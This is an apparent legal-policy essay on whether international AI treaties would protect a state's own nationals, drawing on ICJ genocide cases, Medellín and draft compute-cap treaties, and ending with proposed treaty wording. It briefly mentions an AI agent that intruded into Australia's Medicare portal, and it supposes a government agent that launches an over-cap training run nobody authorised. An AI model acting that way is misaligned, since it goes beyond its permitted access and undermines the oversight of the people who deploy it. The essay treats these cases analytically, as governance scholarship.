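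The International Court of Justice went further in *Belgium v. Senegal* in 2012. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of mass torture, had fled to Senegal. The Torture Convention of 1984 required Senegal to prosecute him or extradite him, and for years it did neither. The Court held that every party to that convention has a common interest in the others' compliance, so Belgium could sue without showing any special interest of its own. Xue reads the case more narrowly. Belgian courts already had complaints against Habré and Belgium had asked for his extradition, so in her view Belgium was specially affected anyway. Her account of the facts is fair, but the Court expressly declined to rely on them.

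### The Gambia sues Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of massacres, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The Rohingya were Myanmar's own people in the sense that they lived there, but Myanmar has denied them citizenship for decades, as Amnesty International's secretary general points out in Outlook India's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingya, Cites 10,000 Deaths*. Most had no other nationality, so they had no foreign government to bring a claim for them.

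The Gambia, a West African country with no connection to the events, sued Myanmar in November 2019 with the backing of the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Myanmar objected that only an injured state could sue, and that a state could not claim for people who were not its nationals. It also argued that Bangladesh was the natural claimant, and that Bangladesh's reservation to Article IX, the clause that sends disputes under the convention to the Court, barred The Gambia as well.

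In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), the ICJ rejected these objections by 15 votes to 1. It relied on its 1951 advisory opinion, which found that parties to the Genocide Convention have no interests of their own in it, only a common interest in its purposes, and so there is no "perfect contractual balance" between each state's rights and duties. The Court concluded that each party owes its duties to all the others and that any party may invoke them in court, because in many situations no state could sue if the claimant needed a special interest.

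The victims' nationality did not matter, because The Gambia was not exercising diplomatic protection. The Court observed that "victims of genocide are often nationals of the State allegedly in breach". This supports the wide reading of clause B, the sample duty to "protect persons from dangerous AI systems", because the Genocide Convention does not mention a state's own nationals either, yet the Court treated them as obvious beneficiaries.

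### Judge Xue's dissent

Xue accepted that The Gambia was not exercising diplomatic protection, but she still wanted some link between the claimant and the alleged acts, such as territory or nationality. Her best evidence is the negotiating record. In 1948 Greece, Peru, Poland and Iran raised doubts about a clause that would cover a state's genocide against its own nationals. The American delegation warned of "serious objections" if the clause meant a state could be sued for damages over its treatment of its own subjects. India feared flimsy accusations from unfriendly states and persuaded the others to replace "at the request of any of the High Contracting Parties" with "at the request of any of the parties to the dispute".

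She also compares Article IX with Article 33 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets any party refer "any alleged breach" by another to the court in Strasbourg. She argues that states know how to give every party standing and did not do so in the Genocide Convention in 1948.

Xue's historical evidence is strong, and the majority does not discuss the American statement in its reasoning on standing. But negotiators left "responsibility of a State for genocide" in the final text without limiting it to foreign victims. On Xue's reading, if a government destroyed a minority inside its borders and no one escaped, probably no state could sue. The majority's result fits the convention's purpose much better. Even Xue did not suggest that the convention permits a state to destroy its own people. In her view, dismissing the case would have ruled out only one way of settling the dispute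 and left Myanmar's duties unchanged.

Her practical objection, that a distant state cannot investigate for itself, is also reasonable. The Gambia depended heavily on UN investigators. IIMM's *ICJ*, a page from the UN body that collects evidence on crimes in Myanmar, notes that the judges gave considerable weight to its witness statements and analytical reports. A state suing over another country's AI developers would need similar evidence, perhaps from one of the inspection bodies that campaigners have proposed for AI.

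### The judgment of November 2026

The Court decided the merits on 19 November 2026, holding by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the judges found good evidence that at least 10,000 people died but did not settle on a final figure.

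The Court made two other findings that are closer to what an AI treaty would involve. It found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by individuals acting alongside its security forces, and that it had never passed the legislation the convention requires. The Court ordered Myanmar to pass that legislation. A country with no victims of its own thus obtained an order about another country's domestic law, which is what Australia would want if it complained that the United States had not regulated OpenAI.

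The Court also ordered reparation for the Rohingya, including their safe return and compensation where restitution cannot repair the harm. *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The International Law Commission acknowledged that it was partly developing the law when it provided for such requests in Article 48, and the new judgment gives the rule much stronger support.

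In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the ICJ examined citizenship among Myanmar's discriminatory laws and policies but declined The Gambia's request to order Myanmar to make all Rohingya citizens. According to EJIL: Talk!, the Court considered such an order beyond what was appropriate in the circumstances, and two judges criticised the refusal. A court might be just as reluctant to write a government's licensing rules for AI.

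Compensation is still undecided. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done and propose an amount (Mail & Guardian, *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling*, 2026). A government spokeswoman called the ruling unfair the next day (AFP, *CORRECTED: Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'*, 2026). The Court cannot enforce its judgments. If Myanmar ignores this one, The Gambia can go to the UN Security Council, which can decide whether to act (Mint, *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*).

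### Whether an AI treaty would allow the same claim

The Gambia needed a common interest in Myanmar's compliance and a clause that gave the Court jurisdiction. Judge ad hoc Claus Kress, in a declaration published by the ICJ (2022), stressed that these are separate requirements. Several of the treaties that negotiators might copy for AI would probably meet only one of them:

| Treaty | Common interest in how a party treats its own people? | Can one party take another to court? |
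|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Yes | Yes, unless either has a reservation to Article IX |
| Torture Convention | Yes | Yes, after attempts at negotiation and arbitration, unless either has opted out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Probably | Only if both agree |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Probably | Only if both agree |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Arguable | No, the treaty only requires consultation |

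Jurisdiction would be the harder condition to meet for the countries that matter most. The United States and China both have reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention, and in 1999 the Court dismissed a case by Yugoslavia against the United States because of the American reservation. Some states have also accepted the Court's general jurisdiction over international disputes, but the United States ended its acceptance in the 1980s and China has no such acceptance in force. No party could sue either country over an AI treaty unless that country agreed to a new jurisdiction clause, even if the treaty clearly protected the country's own citizens.

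The common interest would depend on how negotiators framed the treaty. If its preamble concerned the safety of people everywhere, and the parties promised to test and license systems for that purpose, a court could reason much as it did about genocide and find that every party has an interest in American tests that protect Americans.

A treaty might instead be an exchange of promises, in which the United States limits the size of its models because China does the same. This exchange is close to the contractual balance that the Court contrasted with the Genocide Convention. China could argue that the American promise existed to protect China, but the United States could reply that China therefore had no right to complain about a dosing system that had killed only Americans.

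Even then, China would have a remedy if the United States breached the central bargain. If an American company secretly trained a model above the agreed limit and the treaty made the United States responsible, China could claim to be an injured state under Article 42, because the breach would undermine its reason for holding back. Enforcing the limit might protect Americans too. But China would not have this remedy for duties that affect only people in the United States, such as checking a model that decides welfare claims, because neglecting those duties does not radically change another state's position.

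A treaty can be both a bargain between states and a protection of their shared interests. The Commission gave a regional nuclear-free zone as an example of a collective interest under Article 48, although each state in the zone also gains from its neighbours' restraint. A court would have to look at each duty separately, and would face a difficult argument if the treaty did not mention a common interest.

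### The victims' own route

A citizen who does not want to wait for a foreign government to act can usually go only to a domestic court, apart from the complaint procedures under human rights treaties. In the United States, a treaty helps her in court only if it is self-executing, meaning that courts apply it without further legislation.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows how hard that can be. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen who had lived in the United States since childhood, took part in the rape and murder of two girls in Houston in 1993. A treaty on consular relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified, but they never did. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that American courts had to review the convictions of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts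 to comply, but Texas refused.

The US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but found that American courts did not have to apply it as law. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the decisions of the International Court of Justice. Roberts read this as a promise that the political branches would act, and held that the president could not turn it into domestic law without Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August.

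Justice Breyer, dissenting, noted that the US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. He also thought it unreasonable to look for a clear statement about domestic courts in a treaty among many countries. Some countries apply treaties directly and others, such as the United Kingdom, never do, so negotiators have little reason to write one rule for all of them. That is a good argument against reading much into an AI treaty's silence on the point. But the majority's approach is still the law, and it leaves the citizen with a serious problem.

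Suppose an American company's dosing system injures a woman in Ohio after the United States has ratified a treaty containing clause B. The clause's "shall" is firmer than "undertakes", but the duty falls on "Each Party", and a judge would have to invent the safety rules. The Senate could also declare the treaty non-self-executing, as it did with the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Even if a court found the clause self-executing, American courts generally presume that treaties give private people no right to sue.

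She would face a further obstacle with either defendant, because the clause places no duty on the company, and the federal government is immune from suit unless Congress has consented. Even if Australia won at the International Court of Justice, *Medellín* would probably stop her from enforcing that judgment in an American court.

Implementing legislation could change her position completely. If Congress required developers to test dosing systems and let injured patients sue those that did not, she would rely on the statute and hardly need the treaty. She might still cite the treaty where the statute was unclear, because American courts have long preferred to read unclear statutes consistently with international law. But courts may also read an implementing statute more narrowly than its words, as in *Bond*, the case of the Pennsylvania poisoner.

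Dutch courts are more open to treaties, because the constitution lets them apply treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone, even against a conflicting statute. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights to uphold an order that the government cut greenhouse gas emissions. A patient in Rotterdam could at least ask a judge to apply clause B directly, though the judge might well find "protect persons" too vague to apply without a law specifying what the government must do.

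## Draft treaties to cap or halt advanced AI: what they require of a state at home

A treaty is more useful to a country's residents if it specifies what their government must do about AI developers. Researchers and campaigners have published several draft treaties that try to do this, but no government has adopted one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the Council of Europe's convention gives states no duty aimed at general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT.

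The drafts would restrict advanced AI models mainly by limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train one. None is in force, but their wording matters because negotiators often borrow from existing texts, as ENMOD's negotiators did from the Biological Weapons Convention.

### "Develop" and "permit"

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current techniques. The drafters admit they are "not well-versed in international law", but they deal with domestic developers quite carefully.

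Article I starts much like clause A, the sample duty not to "develop or deploy dangerous AI systems". It then requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", and not to "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance toward it. Because of these added duties, Article I covers OpenAI, while clause A does not if a court reads it literally.

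A company could argue that its next model would not be superintelligent, and nobody could safely test that claim, because the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article II therefore presumes that unauthorised development above the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence.

Article IV sets those limits by the number of calculations performed during training. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23. A party must not conduct such a run or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. It must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance to a new international agency, which may order a pause. Companies may carry out smaller runs without approval.

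Other articles require the government to act at home. It must make sure that any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) is in a facility it has declared to the agency. It must also set up or empower a domestic agency and pass laws that punish banned research.

If a court read "prevent" as the Seabed Disputes Chamber read "ensure", a run that a company had hidden well would not automatically put the United States in breach. But the government would be in breach if it failed to register the chips, pass the penalties or halt any illegal run it discovered.

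In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the cap and most of the duties but gives the United States and China much more control. Under the earlier draft, a medium-sized training run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. Under the revised version, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, so OpenAI would need a Chinese official's signature to train a medium-sized model in the United States.

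Scher and colleagues point out that the United States has restricted private industry to carry out treaties before. Besides the chemical weapons statute from the *Bond* case, they cite amendments to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Their agreement would let private owners keep their chips, subject to monitoring. If the US government seized any, the Constitution would require compensation.

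### A broader ban and a system of audits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would require each party to "prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 operations. For systems between 10^21 and 10^24 operations, each party would have to require "any entity" that develops or uses one to show that it follows appropriate safeguards.

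The article on general obligations does not separately forbid the state itself from developing such systems, although the treaty's summary describes it as doing so. This gap probably makes little difference, because a government that prohibited military development while secretly carrying it out would not be performing the treaty in good faith.

Miotti's text is also the clearest on dangers within one country. It defines dangerous AI to include systems that pose severe "global or national security risks". Under Article XI, each party accepts responsibility for regulating developers under its jurisdiction whose activities could pose either kind of threat, so a government could not easily argue that the treaty covers only harm abroad.

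*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends mandatory audits, instead of a fixed ban, for developers above a computing threshold. The audits would cover their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, which made the proposal, would ideally apply it to private and public developers and to civilian and military models.

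This is probably easier for governments to accept than a ban, but it depends on tests that are still unreliable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes the UK's institute as acknowledging that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The US government would also have to either give its testing centre, CAISI, the power to stop a developer or accept pause orders from abroad.

| Proposal | Who is protected? | Whose conduct must the state control? | Who may complain? |
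|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Everyone | Its own and that of "any entity within its jurisdiction" | Any party, to a council of 15 states |
| Scher and colleagues | Everyone | The same | Any party, to a council that starts with the United States and China |
| Miotti | Everyone, including from national threats | Civilian and military developers and users | A party in a dispute, through negotiation or other agreed means |
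| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Everyone | Ideally all developers above the threshold | The institutes could order a pause after an audit |

None of these proposals needs to mention a state's own nationals in order to protect them. The preambles of the two MIRI drafts warn of "the deaths of all people", and a model that could kill everyone is at least as dangerous to people near the laboratory as to people abroad, so a ban on training it protects both. The proposals therefore give almost no support to the narrow reading, on which general words protect only people abroad.

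### A training run that leaves the country

Suppose the United States and Brazil have both joined the treaty set out in the annotated draft, and a company in Texas secretly trains a model past the cap, to 2 × 10^24 operations. When federal inspectors start investigating, the company sends the unfinished model to its subsidiary in Brazil, which continues the training on rented chips.

While the run is in Texas, the United States is in breach if it has no law against such runs. If it has such a law and enforces it seriously, it may not be in breach just because the company managed to hide the run. Once officials find the run, they must report it to the international agency and halt it.

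Brazil then has the same duty, because "any entity within its jurisdiction" includes a foreign-owned company on its territory.

It is harder to say what the United States must still do after the move. If engineers in Texas operate the Brazilian chips remotely, the parent company is arguably still conducting the run, and the United States must stop it. If the subsidiary's own staff take over, Washington could argue that no entity within its jurisdiction is training anything. Article I gives good grounds for rejecting that argument, because sending the model, code and money from Texas is itself an activity that advances toward superintelligence, which the United States must not permit.

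Scher and colleagues anticipated a similar problem with research. Their commentary describes a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. They want each state to be responsible for preventing the part that happens under its jurisdiction. But the paragraph they rely on bars only the treaty's parties from funding, hosting or sharing prohibited research, and doesn't mention companies that do so. The paragraph before it covers companies, but only when they conduct the research. Adding "or permit others within its jurisdiction to" would make the text match the commentary.

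Miotti's draft bans the move as a "transfer" because the model had already passed the cap when the company sent it abroad. If the company had moved it earlier, the ban would not yet have applied, but the duty to regulate systems above 10^21 operations would have.

The protection is weaker if the subsidiary is in a country outside the treaty, because the treaty does not bind that country. The annotated draft sets a presumption against selling AI chips there, but a party need only "assist, or not impede" other parties' reasonable measures to stop development in such places. Those measures can include "Protective Actions" under Article XII against a state or private actor, including cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

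The same article would allow strikes inside a party's territory. The acting state must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Scher and colleagues, whose draft has the same rule, expect that other states could shut down data centres without much harm to people nearby, though they acknowledge that many are close to cities. Enforcement could therefore harm people the treaty is meant to protect from superintelligence.

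The Chemical Weapons Convention clearly extends to a state's citizens abroad, but none of the three treaty texts does, so it is also unclear what happens if an American engineer leaves Texas to work for a laboratory in a country outside the treaty. A state has some legal authority over its citizens abroad, so a lawyer could argue that the engineer is still within American jurisdiction. But "within" more naturally describes a place, and a court would probably want clearer words before finding the United States in breach.

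### Existing models, victims and whistleblowers

The two MIRI drafts mainly control training. Companies could keep running models they trained before the treaty, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. An agent like the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal could therefore do the same without anyone breaching the cap.

Miotti's ban on "possession and use" has no exception for older models. It would almost certainly have covered OpenAI's agent, and Australians and Americans would both have benefited. It would also have banned many chatbots that people use every day, so governments seem much less likely to accept it.

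A cap, like a licensing threshold, does not cover small systems, which probably include the dosing software in the Leeds example. The MIRI drafts also let their technical bodies make exceptions for medical technology.

None of the three treaty texts lets injured people claim compensation. Under the MIRI drafts, any party may raise a concern even if it has suffered no harm, so China could complain about an illegal training run in Texas. The other government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council finds a breach, it can call for sanctions or require the state to give up AI hardware. No court is involved, and an American living near the data centre could not start the process.

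The MIRI drafts' clearest duty toward a state's own people as individuals is to protect whistleblowers. Article X requires parties to prevent dismissal, imprisonment and other retaliation against people who report suspected violations in good faith. It covers employees and public officials regardless of nationality, and makes non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against them. If the United States jailed an American engineer for telling the international agency about a secret training run, it would breach the treaty, and any other party could complain.

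The drafts could also burden those same people by proposing interviews with AI researchers and monitoring of where they work. The annotated version also proposes monitoring their "whereabouts", a word that Scher and colleagues dropped. They accept that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and centralise chips, but think that a race to superintelligence would be more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. Their article on monitoring protects confidential information but gives researchers no way to challenge being monitored. Negotiators should add one, since the treaty would require states to watch people who may have done nothing wrong.

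The cap applies to state-run projects as well as private ones, whereas the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. But Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, so a military laboratory might find it easier than a company to hide a violation.

### Whether domestic politics would defeat these duties

A government can accept all these duties and still fail to control its own officials and companies. ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, relies on national regulators that are independent of political decisions. Such independence is hard to imagine in China, where regulators answer to the ruling party. In 2020, for example, Chinese authorities blocked a share sale by the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation.

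Local officials may also have reasons to protect developers. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air-quality monitors to shield their industries. Enforcement improved only after the central government sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a province that hopes to become an AI centre could similarly protect a laboratory by delaying inspections or altering safety assessments.

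Companies might mislead both levels of government. The retailer Pinduoduo released apps that exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data, and its internal controls did not prevent this. An AI company could train several models below the cap, merge them into a stronger one and have its own reviewers certify that the company had followed the rules.

These examples concern compliance and don't weaken the legal duty. If local officials helped a laboratory evade the cap, their conduct would count as China's, and China could not use domestic politics as an excuse. China would be in a worse legal position than if the company had deceived everyone, though that would not stop the training run.

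China's civil nuclear regulators work within party-led ministries, alongside international inspectors, and by most accounts they have done well, so their record is not evidence that regulators must be independent. Competent staff and outside checks may matter more than formal independence, and they are easier for a treaty to require.

The drafters rely mainly on inspection to check that a state complies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could deliberately undermine its own effort to bring chips into declared facilities, so they would add foreign intelligence, whistleblower reports and challenge inspections, which allow outside inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours.

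This reply is convincing for the largest data centres, which use too much power to hide easily, but less so for smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think it is unclear whether inspectors could find a site with 1,000 chips. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days, so a hidden site of that size could break the cap before anyone knew to look for it.

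Scher and colleagues' voting rule is another weakness, because a challenge inspection needs the consent of every council member. The council begins with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The annotated draft requires only a majority of 15 council members, which is much better for people whose own government is cheating. But the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, and Scher and colleagues designed their council around the need to include both.

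### When a government's own agent breaks the treaty

Governments also use AI agents, which may do things no official told them to do. Suppose a US agency asks an agent to improve one of the agency's models, and the agent starts a training run above the treaty's cap. The United States might argue that it never decided to break the treaty.

That defence would probably fail under the ordinary rules. A public agency's conduct counts as the state's even when the agency exceeds its authority, and it would be odd to give the government a better defence because it had handed the work to software. But the International Law Commission wrote its rules with people and organisations in mind, so there is some room for argument.

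*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to close that gap by interpreting the existing rules in light of new technology, so that the actions of agents a state deploys count as the state's own. It rejects making the agents legal persons, which is sensible, because a government might try to blame an agent that had legal personhood. States could also settle in the treaty itself whether an agent's actions count as the state's.

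The paper mainly proposes a technical measure, which is for a state to build its AI agents to follow instructions except where these would violate a particular treaty. An agent working for a US agency would then refuse to start the illegal run. If this worked, it would help people at home as well as abroad, because the agent would refuse whoever the likely victims were. The agent would still have to interpret the treaty correctly. It could follow a numerical cap much more easily than a duty to "protect persons", which it could hardly apply more reliably than the lawyers who disagree about it.

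*Treaty-Following AI* leaves aside agents that private companies deploy. For OpenAI's agents, the question remains whether the government did enough to regulate the company.

### What governments accept in late 2026

In September 2026, about twenty countries and the EU called for international action on advanced AI. The United States rejects centralised international control, which for now rules out an agency like the one in the annotated draft. Any of these drafts would also require the United States to replace September's voluntary White House accord with binding rules.

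The annotated draft lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but the state must first give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice, so that members could respond quickly if a non-member began building a large data centre. A shorter period would make joining less risky for governments but give residents less time to object before they lost the treaty's protection.

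Finke also assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, duties that matter mostly to people at home are the easiest to neglect, because other governments are less likely to notice breaches.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. In September, the United States and China agreed to a small step of that kind, a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese network, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing, but the agreement would not require it to regulate the company that built the agent or to warn people in the United States.

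## Treaty wording that would settle the question

Existing treaties give very different answers on whom they protect, whose conduct they cover and who may complain.

| Treaty | Whom does it protect? | Whose conduct does it cover? | Who may complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's AI convention | People at home, through their existing human rights | Public bodies and their contractors; other companies by a method each state chooses | Any party, but only through negotiation or other agreed means |
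| Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) | Other parties | The state's own, and private conduct that would harm another party | Any party, to the UN Security Council |
| Space Liability Convention | Everyone except the launching state's nationals and foreigners involved in the launch | State and private launches | A state, mainly for its nationals or for people hurt on its territory |
| Nuclear liability conventions | Victims of any nationality | The plant operator's | The injured person, in a national court |
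| Fourth Geneva Convention, most protections | Civilians in the hands of a state that is not their own | States', and individuals' for the gravest crimes | A party to the conflict, by requesting an inquiry |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Everyone | The state's own, and private conduct through criminal law | Any party, to the treaty's own bodies; a court only if both sides agree |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Individuals, society and the environment | Every operator of a civil nuclear plant | Any party, by asking questions at review meetings |
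| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Everyone within the state's territory and jurisdiction | The state's own, and private conduct through due diligence | Individuals and other parties, if the state has accepted the procedure |
| Genocide Convention | Members of the protected groups, whatever their nationality | The state's own, and that of people it must stop and punish | Any party, to the International Court of Justice, unless a reservation blocks it |

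The most important difference is the object of the verb. ENMOD bans damage to "any other State Party", so it doesn't cover victims at home. The chemical weapons ban covers weapons and the nuclear safety treaty regulates power stations, so neither has to describe a victim.

A scope clause can widen or narrow the object of a treaty obligation but cannot replace it. ENMOD's parties must prevent violations "anywhere under [their] jurisdiction or control", but a state that floods its own valley does not violate the treaty, which bans only harm to other parties. The scope clause of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights includes "all individuals" on a state's territory, while that of the Fourth Geneva Convention excludes the state's own nationals.

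It also matters whether the duty attaches to an activity or to an injured state. A duty to license a reactor applies before anyone is hurt and protects whoever lives nearby. A duty to compensate requires a claimant, and if the claimant must be a foreign state, people at home are usually not covered. The nuclear liability conventions avoid this by letting the injured person sue.

The two sample clauses therefore need different changes. The object of Clause A ("Each Party shall not develop or deploy dangerous AI systems") is well chosen, but the clause covers only what the state itself does. Clause B ("Each Party shall protect persons from dangerous AI systems") may well cover companies, but the meaning of "persons" is open to dispute.

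### Naming people without leaving others out

The shortest repair to clause B is to name the people in doubt:

> Each Party shall protect all persons, including its own nationals, from dangerous AI systems.

This wording decides the case of a model that wrongly cuts off welfare payments in one American state and harms nobody abroad. On the narrow reading of the original clause, the United States owed nothing under the treaty to the people who lost their payments.

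A government could object to covering its own citizens because they can already vote and sue, which is why the space treaty negotiators left them out. In the United States, Justice Thomas's opinion in *Bond*, the Pennsylvania poisoning case, would also raise doubts about whether the Constitution allows treaty promises on purely domestic matters. But covering citizens would require little extra in practice, because an order to fix a model usually protects both citizens and foreigners, so few governments are likely to stay out of a treaty over this wording alone.

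Mentioning nationals in clause B could allow a state to argue that other articles exclude them. Suppose Article 2 contains the new clause, Article 7 requires each party to warn "persons at risk" after an incident, and Article 9 requires a remedy for "affected persons". A government's lawyer could argue that the drafters knew how to mention nationals, did so in Article 2, and therefore left them out of Articles 7 and 9. Lawyers call this reasoning *expressio unius*, meaning that the mention of one thing implies the exclusion of another. Judge Xue reasoned similarly when she compared the Genocide Convention with the European Convention on Human Rights. A court could reject the argument by relying on the treaty's purpose.

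The same thing can happen if one paragraph mentions companies and the next does not, as in Scher and colleagues' draft rules on banned research.

A general scope clause at the front of the treaty avoids the problem:

> In this treaty, "persons" means all human beings, of any nationality or none. No duty is limited to harm that crosses a border, unless an article expressly provides otherwise.

Clause B can then go back to "all persons". The definition also covers stateless people, such as most of the Rohingya, whom the phrase "its own nationals" would exclude. Article 17 of the Council of Europe's convention similarly forbids discrimination in carrying out any of the convention's provisions. The final words of the scope clause are necessary because some duties, such as notifying a foreign government, do depend on a border.

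The disadvantage of a general clause is that it applies to the whole treaty. A government that would accept one duty toward its own citizens may refuse a dozen, so negotiators would have to check every article against the definition before signing.

### Companies, subsidiaries and citizens abroad

Clause A needs an additional duty to control private conduct:

> Each Party shall not develop or deploy dangerous AI systems, and shall prohibit and prevent their development or deployment by anyone else within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control.

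A clause that requires states to "prohibit and prevent" an activity covers OpenAI. The phrase comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, and MIRI uses it too. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the institute modelled its opening article on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to get the bomb. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* deliberately goes further, because its drafters think even one superintelligence would be unacceptable, whoever built it. ENMOD also contains the weaker promise not to assist others. According to the ICRC (2026), its parties may not assist or encourage any "State, group of States or international organization", a list that does not include companies.

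Drafters should also avoid the phrase "any measures it considers necessary", found in the United Nations text of ENMOD's Article IV, because it lets a government decide that very little is necessary.

Clause B needs a matching limit. Without one, a promise to protect all human beings would make Nauru responsible for protecting Californians from OpenAI. The limit should apply to the systems and not to the people:

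> Each Party shall protect all persons from dangerous AI systems developed or deployed within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control.

Governments may fear being held responsible for activities they cannot detect, such as a training run that a company has hidden well. A court would probably read "prevent" as a duty of due diligence, as the Seabed Disputes Chamber read "ensure", and negotiators could make that certain by writing "take all reasonable measures to prevent". The more serious drawback is that fewer states would ratify the treaty. The negotiators of the Council of Europe's convention gave up equal coverage of companies, and GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) says the text contains trade-offs made to achieve consensus.

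The concession has brought few binding commitments so far. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification.

Companies and engineers can also leave the country, so the clause needs another sentence:

> The prohibition extends to a Party's nationals wherever they are, and to foreign companies controlled from its territory.

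A treaty could require each state to regulate its nationals abroad and any foreign company controlled by its own firms. This would cover an American engineer who joins a laboratory in a country outside the treaty, and a Texas company whose Brazilian subsidiary finishes an illegal training run. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to extend their criminal law only to "natural persons" of their nationality abroad, which includes an American chemist but not an American firm's foreign subsidiary. The treaty would need to define "controlled", because a parent company might own 40 per cent of a subsidiary's shares and all of its chips. One workable test is whether the parent can appoint most of the directors or decide which models the subsidiary trains.

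There are strong objections to this sentence. Brazil could fairly complain that American prosecutors were policing Brazilian laboratories, and the subsidiary could receive contradictory orders from two governments. It would help to add a priority rule under which the state where the chips are located acts first, and the parent's home state acts only if the other state is outside the treaty or does nothing. The engineer could also reasonably object to facing prison for work that is legal where she lives. States accepted this for nerve gas, but it is harder to justify for a training run slightly above a numerical limit, so the criminal penalty should apply only to deliberate violations.

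The word "control" would help a treaty cover occupied territory. When Ukraine signed the Council of Europe's convention, it declared that the treaty would not apply in areas under Russian occupation until Ukraine regained control of them. A duty based on control would bind the occupying state there, if that state had joined the treaty.

### Licences, penalties and a regulator

Clause B still lets a government choose its own method of protection. In October 2026 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, suggested to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the country's organisations invest more in website safeguards, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is sensible advice, but a government could treat it as the whole of its duty under clause B. The treaty can rule this out by listing what the state must do:

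> Each Party shall:
> (a) make deliberate violations a crime;
> (b) forbid anyone to train, use internally or release a system listed in the annex without a licence;
> (c) require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them; and
> (d) maintain a regulator, independent of any body that promotes AI, with power to inspect developers and to refuse or suspend licences.

The annex should list uses as well as model sizes, or it would miss the dosing software in the Leeds example. Chemical weapons law already sorts private plants by danger. An OPCW checklist for legislators calls for licences for facilities that produce the most dangerous chemicals and declarations from plants that handle less dangerous ones. National law must also make people and companies report the information the government needs for its own declarations. An AI treaty could similarly require a licence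 for the largest models and for medical dosing systems, and only registration for most others.

Incident reporting is probably the easiest part to agree on. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and elsewhere (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He also agreed that the Medicare intrusion might have gone undiscovered if the company had not sent its email.

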